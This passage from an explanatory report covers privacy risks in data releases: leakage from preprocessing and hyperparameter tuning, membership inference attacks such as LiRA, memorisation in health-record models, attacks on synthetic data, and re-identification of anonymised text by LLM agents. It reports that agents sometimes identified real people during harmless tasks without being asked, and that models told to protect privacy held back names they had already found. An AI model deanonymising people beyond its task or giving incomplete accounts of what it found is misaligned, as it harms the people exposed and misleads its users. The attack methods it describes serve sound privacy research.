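**Cleaning the data.** Statistical agencies fill in missing answers and reweight the rest before publishing, and *Differential privacy in statistical agencies challenges and opportunities* (2025) warns that a true guarantee would require them to rebuild these processes. Suppose a hospital counts its patients over 50, and gives the 100 patients with no recorded age the average age of the others, 50.1. If removing one old patient lowers that average to 49.9, all 100 drop out of the count, but the hospital has added only enough noise to hide a change of 1. Filling in missing values after the release does not weaken the guarantee.

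**Setting value ranges.** A program that generates synthetic patients needs a range of ages to draw from. Suppose it takes that range from the youngest and oldest patients in the table, and the only patient over 58 is 93. A synthetic patient in their eighties then reveals that the table included someone at least that old. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, using measurements of 4,898 wines. They generated synthetic data with and without one unusual wine, two of whose values (289 and 440) were far above the highest among the others (146.5 and 366.5). They used ε = 1 each for preparing the data and for the generator.

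When the software took the ranges directly from the data, the attack could tell almost perfectly whether the wine was included. When the ranges came from outside, or from a differentially private estimate, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one case. A private estimate stopped it even when ε was 100. Other attacks might still work at ε = 100, since this one relies on simple statistics such as each column's minimum and maximum.

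The remedy is to take ranges from a public source, such as a census codebook, or to use part of the privacy budget to estimate them. Either may make the data less useful. *Synthetic Data* (2020) found that ranges and other details taken from the raw records greatly improved differentially private synthetic data, but removed much of the protection for unusual records.

Developers usually train a model many times with different settings, such as the size of each adjustment, and keep the best version. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed how the choice of settings can leak information about the training data. They trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial points, then again after adding eight outliers. The best value of its one setting changed, so anyone who saw the chosen value could tell whether the outliers were there. They constructed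 the example to show this leak, and a single setting can reveal only a little information, but adding noise in the final training run does not prevent the leak.

If every trial run is differentially private with privacy loss ε, publishing the best of m runs is also differentially private, but the loss can be as much as m × ε. Papernot and Steinke proved that the loss is only 2ε if developers draw the number of runs at random from a suitable distribution and publish only the best result. An earlier method gave 3ε. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) found that the general limit on this loss is nearly exact for a specially constructed procedure but overstates the loss for the usual noisy training.

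These results also require the scoring to be private. Developers often score each version on records held out of training. The ε for training does not protect the people in those records, and if the scores are exact, one person's record could determine which version is chosen. The scores need their own noise, but the two amounts of ε don't need to be added together if no one is in both datasets. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends tuning on similar public data where possible and otherwise stating which uses of the private data ε covers.

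Publishing a model's exact accuracy can reveal a patient's diagnosis even if the model was trained with differential privacy. Suppose the hospital trains a model with ε = 1 to predict whether a patient has diabetes, and reports that it is right for seven of the eight patients. An attacker who knows seven of the records runs the model on them and finds it right for six. The model must then be right about the eighth patient, so its prediction reveals whether she has diabetes. If it had been right for all seven, it would have to be wrong about her, and her true status would be the opposite of its prediction.

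Companies that sell synthetic data create the same problem when they publish privacy scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) examined twelve suppliers in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*. All twelve used tests or filters based on the distance between synthetic and real records, and seven also offered differential privacy. The scores come from exact comparisons with the training records, so an attacker can change a dataset slightly and see how its score changes. With access to a generator and its scores, the researchers reconstructed 78–100% of the outliers in five datasets. The attack still worked when only the generator was differentially private. It needs repeated access to the scores, so a single published score is much less dangerous.

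**Releasing updates.** Steinke gives the example of an employer who pays for health insurance and sees how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the number goes up on the day someone takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess why. Adding noise to each update prevents this, but weekly counts of the same employees at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 52 over a year. Retraining a model each month on a growing file adds up in a similar way for everyone who stays in it. If each update covers only new patients, each person is counted once and the total stays at ε = 1.

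Noise chosen to protect a single row gives weaker protection to a person who appears in several rows. For example, a data holder who joins patients to their prescriptions before adding noise may end up with ten rows for one patient. Noise that protects each row at ε = 1 then protects that patient only at ε = 10, a weaker guarantee. NIST describes the usual fix, which is to limit the number of rows kept per person and increase the noise to match. Raising the limit keeps more data but requires more noise.

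The table below shows what happens to each kind of guarantee after the most common operations.

| Operation | Only names removed | k-anonymity | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the release alone | The model reveals no more than the rows do, but they may identify people | The model reveals no more than the table does, but k sets no limit on what it reveals about diagnoses | Same ε |
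| Impute values from the release alone | No new information about anyone | Rows may become unique, but with no new information about anyone | Same ε |
| Join to outside data | May identify people | Holds only for the quasi-identifiers that the holder listed | ε still limits what the release adds |
| Release again about the same people | Attackers may link a person's rows across releases | Can fail at the second release | The values of ε add up, or grow more slowly under tighter rules |
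| Tune on the original records | No guarantee to lose, but the settings may expose unusual records | Does not cover the chosen settings | Fails unless ε includes the tuning, which costs up to mε for m runs, or 2ε to 3ε for a random number of runs |

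## What trained models and synthetic data reveal about the original records

A model trained only on a published table adds no risk, but a hospital may keep its records private and release only something computed from them, such as a program that predicts diabetes or a table of artificial patients. Without differential privacy, nobody has proved a limit on what outsiders can learn from such a release. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who attack these releases and count how often they succeed.

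### How membership inference works

Models often give more confident answers about records they trained on than about new ones. For example, a model might assign a 99% probability of diabetes to a diabetic patient in its training data, but only 85% to a similar patient who wasn't in it. Membership inference uses this difference to work out whether a person's record was in the training data.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed the version that most later work builds on. Their attacker has a person's complete record and can send queries to the model, but can't see inside it. The attack has four steps:

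1. The attacker collects records similar to the hospital's, perhaps from another hospital, and trains several "shadow models" on them in the same way as the hospital trained its own.
2. He queries each shadow model with the records he trained it on and with others he held back. He knows which are which, so he can label every answer "in" or "out".
3. He trains another model, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
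4. He sends the target's record to the hospital's model and gives its answer to the attack model, which estimates the probability that the record was in the training data.

The attack tries to determine whether a particular record was used to train a model. Against models that Google's and Amazon's online services had built from 10,000 shopping records, its median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy against Google's service was still 90% when the attacker had no similar records and generated artificial ones by querying the target model. For a model trained on Texas hospital stays, accuracy was over 70%. Customers could do little to prevent the attack because the services gave them almost no control over overfitting.

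An attacker who already has a person's whole record learns only that the record was in the data, which matters most when everyone in the data has the same disease.

### False alarms and average accuracy

Suppose two attackers each examine 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not. The first flags 550 of the members and 450 of the others. He is right about 55% of people, but each person he flags has only a 55% chance of being a member. The second flags only 50 people, all of them members. His accuracy is lower, at 52.5%, but he has exposed 50 people with certainty.

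A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge these attacks by how many training records they detect when they wrongly flag very few other records, such as 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks performed poorly on this measure. The researchers' own attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false alarm rates.

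In LiRA, the attacker runs a separate test for each target. To attack the 31-year-old woman with migraine, he trains many shadow models, some with her record and some without, and measures each model's error on her record. The two sets of errors form two bell curves. He then measures the hospital model's error on her record and calculates how much more likely that error is under one curve than the other. The curves may be far apart for an unusual patient, but for a typical one they nearly coincide and the attacker learns almost nothing.

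Even a 1% false alarm rate produces mostly wrong identifications when members are rare, as in the earlier example of searching a city. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) retested the attack with at most 10% members. The models used standard methods to avoid overfitting, and the attacker had to choose a threshold without access to the real training data. LiRA was less effective than earlier tests had suggested, and its positive results were less reliable.

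### Models of health records

Several research groups have trained models on sequences of medical codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Given the start of a patient's history, these models generate a likely continuation, as a language model does with text. An attacker who knows part of someone's history could try to get the rest by entering that part into the model.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on de-identified American hospital records from the public MIMIC-IV collection. They removed any codes for a sensitive condition from part of a patient's record, gave the model what remained, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the condition.

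| Sensitive diagnosis | Share of patients who have it | Patients flagged from basic details such as age | Patients flagged from first 50 codes | Share of those flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age learns nothing, but one who knows 50 of the patient's codes does much better than guessing from the overall rates. The model still flagged only 2–11% of the patients who had these conditions.

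A model can predict a diagnosis correctly without having memorised the patient's record. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 immune cells, a diagnosis a doctor might also suspect. In another it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls. The researchers considered the second case more suspicious because nothing in the prompt clearly pointed to the diagnosis. They then changed the patient's age in some prompts that had revealed a diagnosis. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. A membership inference test on 10,000 records found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

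Any good medical model predicts better from a longer history, so the rise from 0 to 202 flags can't show memorisation by itself. Showing memorisation requires a comparison with patients the model never trained on. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a similar model trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. When the model continued patients' histories, its accuracy was only 0.6–0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for others, and only when it was given a long history.

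They also tried to extract diagnoses of depression. For 300 training patients and 300 others, all with depression, they gave the model the shortest opening part of the patient's record that matched no other training patient's. The model generated a depression code in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. It also generated one in 11–12% of continuations for patients who never had depression, so an attacker who saw the code would learn little. The test may have missed some leakage, because the prompts were short and a diagnosis may appear much later in a record.

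In their most sensitive test, the researchers added a randomly chosen A or B to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. A medical history can't predict a random letter, so a model that does better than chance must have memorised something about the patients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. It had memorised a little, but few of its correct predictions had high confidence. When the researchers deliberately overfitted a model to only 1,000 patients, it scored 1.000, which confirmed that the test could detect memorisation and showed how badly a model can leak if its developer trains it too long on a small dataset.

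### More patients, or coarser records

The number of patients needed in the training data before a model stops exposing them depends on which patients the developer wants to protect. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) measured this for image classifiers in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*. They took large models already trained on public images and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a smaller, private dataset. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with LiRA, using 256 shadow models.

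The attacker's advantage, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as much data halved it. A simplified model provably follows the same rule. But for the most exposed individual in a set of medical images, the advantage fell much more slowly, and halving it would take about 13 times as much data.

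The researchers extrapolated these trends to estimate how many examples a two-class model needs before LiRA detects no more people than differential privacy with ε = 1 would allow:

| False alarm rate | Whose risk | Examples needed per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Average person | 160 |
| 1% | Average person | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | Average person | 19,000 |
| 10% | Most exposed person | 7,000,000 |

A large hospital could therefore have enough diabetic patients to protect the average one from this attack. No hospital has seven million patients with one disease, and a hospital may not have even 2,700 with a rare disease, where being in the data is most revealing. The estimates apply only to this attack, and the researchers expect models trained from scratch to be more vulnerable than fine-tuned ones. In the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's article *How can we ensure anonymity of AI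 systems?*, Antti Honkela, one of the researchers, concludes that developers who train on sensitive data need privacy technologies such as differential privacy.

Another option is to coarsen the records before training. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, sorted training records into groups of at least k for which the original model made similar predictions. They replaced every record in a group with one real record from near the group's middle, retrained the model and ran a membership inference attack.

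For a model that predicted loan outcomes, the attack's accuracy fell from 67% to 51% at k = 100, while the model's own accuracy stayed at 92%. Training the same kind of model with differential privacy at ε = 10 reduced the attack's accuracy to 50%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy to 81%. On the Adult dataset, k = 50 reduced the attack's accuracy from 58% to 51% without reducing the model's accuracy. The method failed on shopping data with many columns, where even k = 2 cut the model's accuracy from 66% to 24%, while differential privacy cut it to 42%.

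These results are weaker evidence of privacy than they look. Goldsteen and colleagues reported average accuracy, and an attack that is right 51% of the time may still give near-certain answers about a few people. Their tables are also not k-anonymous by Cohen's definition, because the new rows are not coarser versions of the old ones. Each group's rows copy one real person's values, so the model may memorise that person's data better than it would from the original table.

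### Testing the case against worry

Domingo-Ferrer argues that trained models pose little risk, partly on the grounds of plausible deniability. In his example, an attacker knows only a few facts about her neighbour Neil, so a record that matches them may belong to someone else.

But Shokri and colleagues assume an attacker who has the whole record. Few people have identical medical histories, and Stibbe and colleagues could single out patients by a short first part of their histories. If the attacker has the whole record and the attack is reliable, Neil can't plausibly claim that the record belongs to someone else, however small the sample. The argument therefore holds against a curious neighbour, but not against his insurer or a former doctor.

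Domingo-Ferrer also points out that an attacker may find several matching records with different incomes, and so fail to learn Neil's. In another method Domingo-Ferrer describes, the attacker tests Neil's record with each possible income to see which version the model appears to have trained on. Each candidate needs its own membership inference attack, so trying every possibility is infeasible if the unknown part of a record contains 64 bits of information or more. Reconstructing whole records this way is therefore impractical, but an attacker who lacks only a diagnosis and has four possibilities in mind needs just four attacks.

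His strongest evidence is *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026), which he co-wrote. In that review, no attack met all four conditions for a realistic threat: the model is not overfitted, its accuracy is competitive, the attack's answers are reliable, and the attack takes a reasonable amount of computation. LiRA and another leading attack, RMIA, gave reliable answers on most datasets but generally failed the other conditions.

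The cost condition protects large models much better than small ones. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one attack met every condition except cost, because it required training 50 extra models. Almost nobody could train 50 copies of a large language model, but a model that predicts diabetes from a table of data may take only minutes to train.

Avoiding overfitting takes a careful developer with enough data, and a hospital that trains on a few hundred patients may not be able to do it. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025), from Domingo-Ferrer's own research group, examines other reasons why some records remain vulnerable and proposes defences for those records.

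Domingo-Ferrer cites a study of language models in which membership inference was barely better than guessing on the original training text but far more effective on fine-tuning text. A hospital would usually adapt a language model to its own notes by fine-tuning it. Domingo-Ferrer is probably right about typical patients in a large, carefully trained model, and the health-record studies support him, but his argument is much weaker for small datasets and for patients with unusual records.

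### How synthetic records are made

A data holder can instead publish artificial records. One method measures a few summary tables, adds noise to them and draws new records from the noisy tables. Suppose the hospital counts its eight patients by age and diagnosis and adds Laplace noise with a spread of 1, setting any negative result to zero:

| Diagnosis | Under 40: true count | Under 40: noisy count | 40 or over: true count | 40 or over: noisy count |
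|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cancer | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Migraine | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

It then makes a second noisy table by sex and diagnosis, in which the counts for cancer are 0.4 women and 1.6 men. Each patient adds one to a single cell in each table, so each table has ε = 1 and the two together have ε = 2.

To create a patient, the program picks a cell from the first table with a probability proportional to its noisy count. The counts add up to 10.2, so it picks "cancer, 40 or over" 30% of the time. It then picks a sex from the cancer row of the second table and gets a man 80% of the time. About a quarter of the artificial patients will therefore be men aged 40 or over with cancer. Drawing records is post-processing, so the hospital can create a million of them without increasing ε.

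The artificial patients reflect only the relationships that the hospital measured. Among the real patients with asthma, the two younger patients are women and the older one is a man. Neither table combines all three columns, so the program chooses an artificial asthma patient's sex without regard to age, and this pattern disappears. A table with many columns has too many combinations to measure. Widely used programs such as MST and AIM therefore measure a selection of small tables and fit a statistical model that connects them. Choosing which tables to measure also uses the original records, so it needs its own share of ε.

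Neural generators learn directly from the records and can learn relationships that nobody chose in advance. CTGAN trains one network to produce artificial records and another to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to make its records more realistic. TabDDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic record in many small steps. Ordinary training uses the exact records, so there is no ε and no proof that the generator hasn't memorised some of them. Developers can get a guarantee by adding noise during training.

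### Recovering hidden values from synthetic data

An attacker can use synthetic data to predict private facts about a real person. Suppose he knows a woman's age, sex and education and wants to know her income. He trains an ordinary classifier on the synthetic records to predict income from the other three columns, then applies it to her details.

In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) trace this approach to Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso. They write that the three researchers' 2022 conference paper, *Synthetic Data*, concluded that synthetic data rarely provide strong anonymity. The paper was also the first to test membership inference on synthetic tables systematically, and it found unusual records particularly vulnerable.

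Golob and colleagues won a 2025 exercise run by NIST in which teams attacked anonymised tables. They then tested 14 attacks against 13 protection methods on five datasets. Most of the methods created synthetic records, but two altered the real table. One removed records with rare combinations of quasi-identifiers to achieve k-anonymity, and the other swapped values between records. Attacks score more for guessing rare values. On the Adult dataset, always guessing the most common value scores about 10 out of 100.

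Attack scores depended far more on the protection method than on the choice of attack. On the Adult dataset, the same simple classifier scored 16.0 against MST with ε = 0.1 and 52.3 against the table with rare records removed. Averaged across the methods, the most sophisticated attack scored only slightly higher than the simple classifier (28.2 versus 26.5), so a data holder can't count on attackers lacking expertise.

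A correct guess may come from a general pattern rather than from the person's own record, as with the insurer and Anna the smoker. To separate the two, the researchers also attacked people whose records had not been used. The table shows how well they guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, where 50 is no better than chance:

| Protection method | People in the data | People not in the data | Gap |
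|---|---|---|---|
| Rare records removed | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Values swapped between records | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (statistical, no added noise) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN (neural) | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

The attackers could guess incomes fairly well from the data produced by Synthpop, which creates records column by column, but they did almost as well for people who were not in the original data. With TabDDPM, their guesses were similarly accurate for outsiders but much more accurate for people in the training data. TabDDPM had therefore memorised individuals, although every record it produced was artificial.

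The average scores do not show who is at risk. TabDDPM exposed the most unusual 10% of people 3.4 times as much as the rest, and American Indians and Alaska Natives seven times as much as white people. Removing rare records had the opposite effect for American Indians and Alaska Natives, because it deleted most of their records. Under that method, Black people, who made up 9.9% of the data, were much more exposed than white people. Under MST, the risk was fairly even across groups.

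Having more people in the data doesn't always improve privacy. When a table of health survey records grew from 1,000 people to 100,000, the attack score against the version without rare records rose from 58.6 to 87.1, because more combinations of values became common enough to publish unaltered. The score against synthetic data from TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7, because the model memorised less about each person.

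For the six generators with differential privacy, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attackers' score on Adult by 5.7–11.4 points. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 added at most 3.4 points more, probably because these generators keep only a limited set of relationships, so once the noise is small there is little more for the attacker to recover. This does not make ε = 1,000 safe. Golob and colleagues cite earlier research in which membership inference against two of the six kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Membership is a single yes-or-no fact, so small differences in the output can reveal it.

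### Distance to the closest real record

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes a variant of the distance test that companies run on synthetic data. The test checks whether each synthetic record is closer to a real record used in training or to one from an equally large set held back from training. If about half are closer to a training record, the generator appears not to have copied its training data.

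The same paper warns against deleting synthetic records that match real ones. Even a generator that has no information about the patients will eventually produce every possible record by chance. If a large enough synthetic table contains every plausible combination except "31, F, migraine", a reader can infer that the company removed it because a real patient has it.

Yao and colleagues attacked synthetic datasets that had passed a distance test, and one case shows why such tests fail. Only one person in the Adult file has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When the researchers trained CTGAN on data that included this person, the value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets, and it never appeared when they left the person out. Anyone who sees the value can therefore tell that this person was in the training data, and the attack scored 0.94 out of 1. All of these datasets passed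 the distance test because country is only one of 15 columns and has little effect on the total distance. The synthetic records with that value were not the closest ones to the real person.

CTGAN had almost no gap in Golob and colleagues' comparison, which shows that a generator can look safe on average and still expose one person almost completely. A differentially private generator would avoid this leak only if its list of countries came from a public source or a private estimate.

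Yao and colleagues also tested diffusion models. All ten synthetic datasets from TabDDPM passed the distance test, but with access to the model's internals, the attack identified more than 20% of the tested training records in each case. It did not wrongly flag any records that were not used in training, though each test had only 200 of these, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Researchers often compare generators by the average distance between synthetic and real records, but this measure also showed no clear relationship with how well the attacks worked.

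Companies use distance tests because they take little computation. Yao and colleagues' attack on the older generators needs a new set of shadow models for each person. Attacking only the records that look most unusual would save effort but miss many vulnerable people. When the researchers attacked all 1,000 records in one Adult sample, 54 scored 0.8 or more, and a significant proportion of the vulnerable records were not among the 100 their screening method had picked.

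## Re-identification from anonymised text

Suppose the hospital also wants to release the discharge letter of the 31-year-old woman with migraine. The letter (invented here) names her and mentions that she plays the cello in an orchestra and that her headaches began the night a lighting rig fell onto the stage. Even if the hospital deletes her name, a reader can look up the accident in a newspaper and find out who was playing.

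Methods made for tables start from a list of columns that might identify people, but a letter has no columns. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a collection of annotated court judgments, treats the possible types of quasi-identifier in text as unbounded, so any element of a document may matter. The American Safe Harbor standard lists 18 types of identifier to remove, none of which covers a detail like a falling lighting rig. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that the standard was designed for tables and suits clinical notes badly.

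K-safety is one attempt to extend k-anonymity to documents. It deletes terms until the remaining text would fit at least K−1 other people as well as its subject (Lison, Pilán and colleagues, 2021, *Anonymisation Models for Text Data*). But the data holder needs a complete list of everything an attacker might know about each of these people, which Lison and colleagues consider feasible only in very narrow domains.

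### Deleting, rewriting and adding noise

In practice, data holders treat a text in one of three ways. Here is what each might do to a sentence from the letter:

| Treatment | Possible result | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ms Keller, 31, a cellist, has had migraines since a lighting rig fell during her concert in Graz. | Nothing |
| Delete or replace names, places and numbers | PATIENT, a cellist, has had migraines since a lighting rig fell during her concert in CITY. | Nothing |
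| Rewrite with a language model | The patient, a performer in her thirties, has had migraines since an accident at work. | Nothing |
| Add noise to each word | Ms Weber, 40, a violinist, has had headaches since a heavy lamp broke during her trip to Linz. | A limit, ε, for each word |

Software can delete only the identifiers it finds. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on one collection of hospital notes and found only 39% of the names in another, where simple dictionary-based tools found 97%. Published detection rates may also be too high. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) found identifiers in clinical notes that both the software and the reference annotations used to score it had missed.

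Language models can also blur details that no list contains, such as the cello. Some rewriting systems use a second model to guess facts about the person, and keep editing until it guesses wrong. This tests the text against only one guesser, so others might still guess correctly.

Only adding noise gives a provable privacy guarantee, but the guarantee differs from the one for tables. A letter concerns one patient, so there are no other patients' records to help conceal theirs. Researchers therefore require that any two possible inputs give similar outputs. If each input is a single word, the guarantee covers only that word, and the ε values add up across the text, as *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) explains. One method tested in *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) used an ε of 1.14 to 1.6 per token. A 300-token letter would then have a total ε of at least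 342, which puts practically no limit on what an attacker can learn.

With a small ε for the whole letter, a letter about migraine and a letter about cancer must produce nearly the same range of outputs, so a reader can learn little about this patient from the result. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describes a compromise that breaks a document into short factual statements, randomly swaps each for another, and has a language model turn the results into prose. The last step is post-processing, so the guarantee covers the finished document. The paper reports useful results at low ε, though any statement in the document may be false.

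Other researchers add noise only to the text they consider risky. *DP-IPI* (2026) alters only the indirect identifiers that its software detects in clinical notes, and the altered notes were about as useful as ordinary de-identified versions. The noise does not protect words the software leaves unchanged, so the method again depends on detection. Two noise methods with the same ε can differ in actual protection, because ε is only an upper limit on privacy loss. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* that, before comparing methods, researchers measure how easily an attacker can tell each method's outputs apart.

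### Interviews with scientists

Language models that can search the web can now cheaply work out who wrote or featured in a text, which used to take a skilled person hours. In December 2025, after redacting some details, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and matched 6 of them to specific publications. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

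Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have understood it differently. Li points out that the script for interviews with a different group, the general workforce, told people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. They judged that their system named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it gave no answer for the other 22. They describe both their count and Li's as uncertain because nobody could confirm the names.

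### Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they could check the answers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a language model agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

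These users had not tried to hide, and someone who wants to stay anonymous probably reveals less. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the share of users they identified. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should be similar for other people, but a system could make more mistakes when the clues are vaguer.

In a larger experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, the language models found 45.1% of the accounts, while an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack found 0.1%. The Netflix attack needs structured data such as film ratings, whereas a language model can compare a career history with years of casual comments. At 90% precision, the share of accounts the language models found fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000.

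People who write more are easier to re-identify. The researchers also split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two sets and tried to match users across the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Language models have also improved the original kind of attack. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models re-identified 79.2% of people in the hardest version of the Netflix problem, which has the fewest clues, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. Agents also sometimes linked clues to a real person during harmless tasks, without being asked.

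### When most people have no match

Every Hacker News user in those tests had a LinkedIn profile to find. In a real attack, many targets have no match anywhere, and each of them is a chance for a false identification. Let π be the share of targets who have a match. Let T be the share of these whom the attacker names correctly, M the share of these whom he names wrongly, and F the share of people without a match to whom he attaches a name anyway. Then

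precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 96%. If only one person in 100 has a match, precision drops to 33%, even though the attack itself is the same.

Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit comments, using 5,000 users with a match and 5,000 without. They estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find at least 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision.

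That estimate is much weaker than it sounds. For precision to be 90% under those conditions, F must be about one in a million, and 5,000 people are far too few to measure such a low rate. The attack must have made no false identifications among them at its strictest setting. But if F were actually 1 in 2,000, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none, and precision would be below 2%. The experiment shows that language models can be very selective about whom they name, but not that an attacker could search a whole population for a handful of people and trust the results.

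### AgentDoxx

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the attack on Anthropic's interviews to all 1,250 and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to repeated checking. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were, so the researchers couldn't tell how many they had missed. They therefore used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews, each based on a real person who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to a page about themselves. Human judges did no better than chance at telling them from real interviews.

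Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five named 47–48% of the people. Three models named 15–28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. The models' confidence was a good guide to accuracy. Among the names that the six strongest combinations rated as high-confidence, 89–97% were right.

The gap between 3.4% and 48% comes partly from the choice of people, all of whom had public pages about themselves. The researchers also used a smaller model on the real interviews. They warn against reading their results as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

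They then compared defences on 143 of the artificial interviews, chosen from those that at least one attacker had already solved:

| Defence | Characters changed | People identified, average of 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Delete the passages that earlier attacks had relied on | 2.64% | 35.1% |
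| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instruct the attacking model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

After masking, the usual treatment for public text datasets, at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the people. A job, a project and a period of time can together identify someone even when the text contains no names. False details protected people better, but some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the interview less reliable for researchers.

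A data holder can't rely on the instruction to protect privacy, although it looks like the best defence in the table, because an attacker can leave it out. The instruction also affected what the models reported more than what they found. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results.

### European court judgments

For several years, researchers have tested re-identification attacks on court judgments published with the parties' names masked. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had masked names, dates, places and other identifying passages. They had a language model fill in each gap using background documents. Their results measure how many masked passages the model restored exactly, not how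 many people it identified.

| Masked passages restored exactly | Attacker has summaries, legal reports and similar texts | Attacker has the original judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers, such as names | 6.6% | 81.5% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 16.2% | 55.2% |
| All | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Outside information made far more difference than the quality of the model. With only general background, a model that reasons step by step restored 15.3% of the passages and an ordinary one restored 14.5%. With the original judgments, they restored 57.2% and 48.7%. The researchers tested only small models.

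*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes another fairly reassuring study of court decisions, which found a low risk of language models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss rulings. Its researchers warned that this could change. Anonymisation seems to work better for court rulings because the parties to an ordinary lawsuit may have left little else online about the dispute. This protection disappears if someone publishes an unmasked copy.

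### Rewriting interviews with AURA

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a defence called AURA for texts like the Anthropic interviews. A language model with web search first picks out the details in an interview that could identify the speaker. A second stage masks the passages containing them, and a third writes several replacements. AURA then chooses the version that reveals least, breaking ties in favour of the one that loses the least content.

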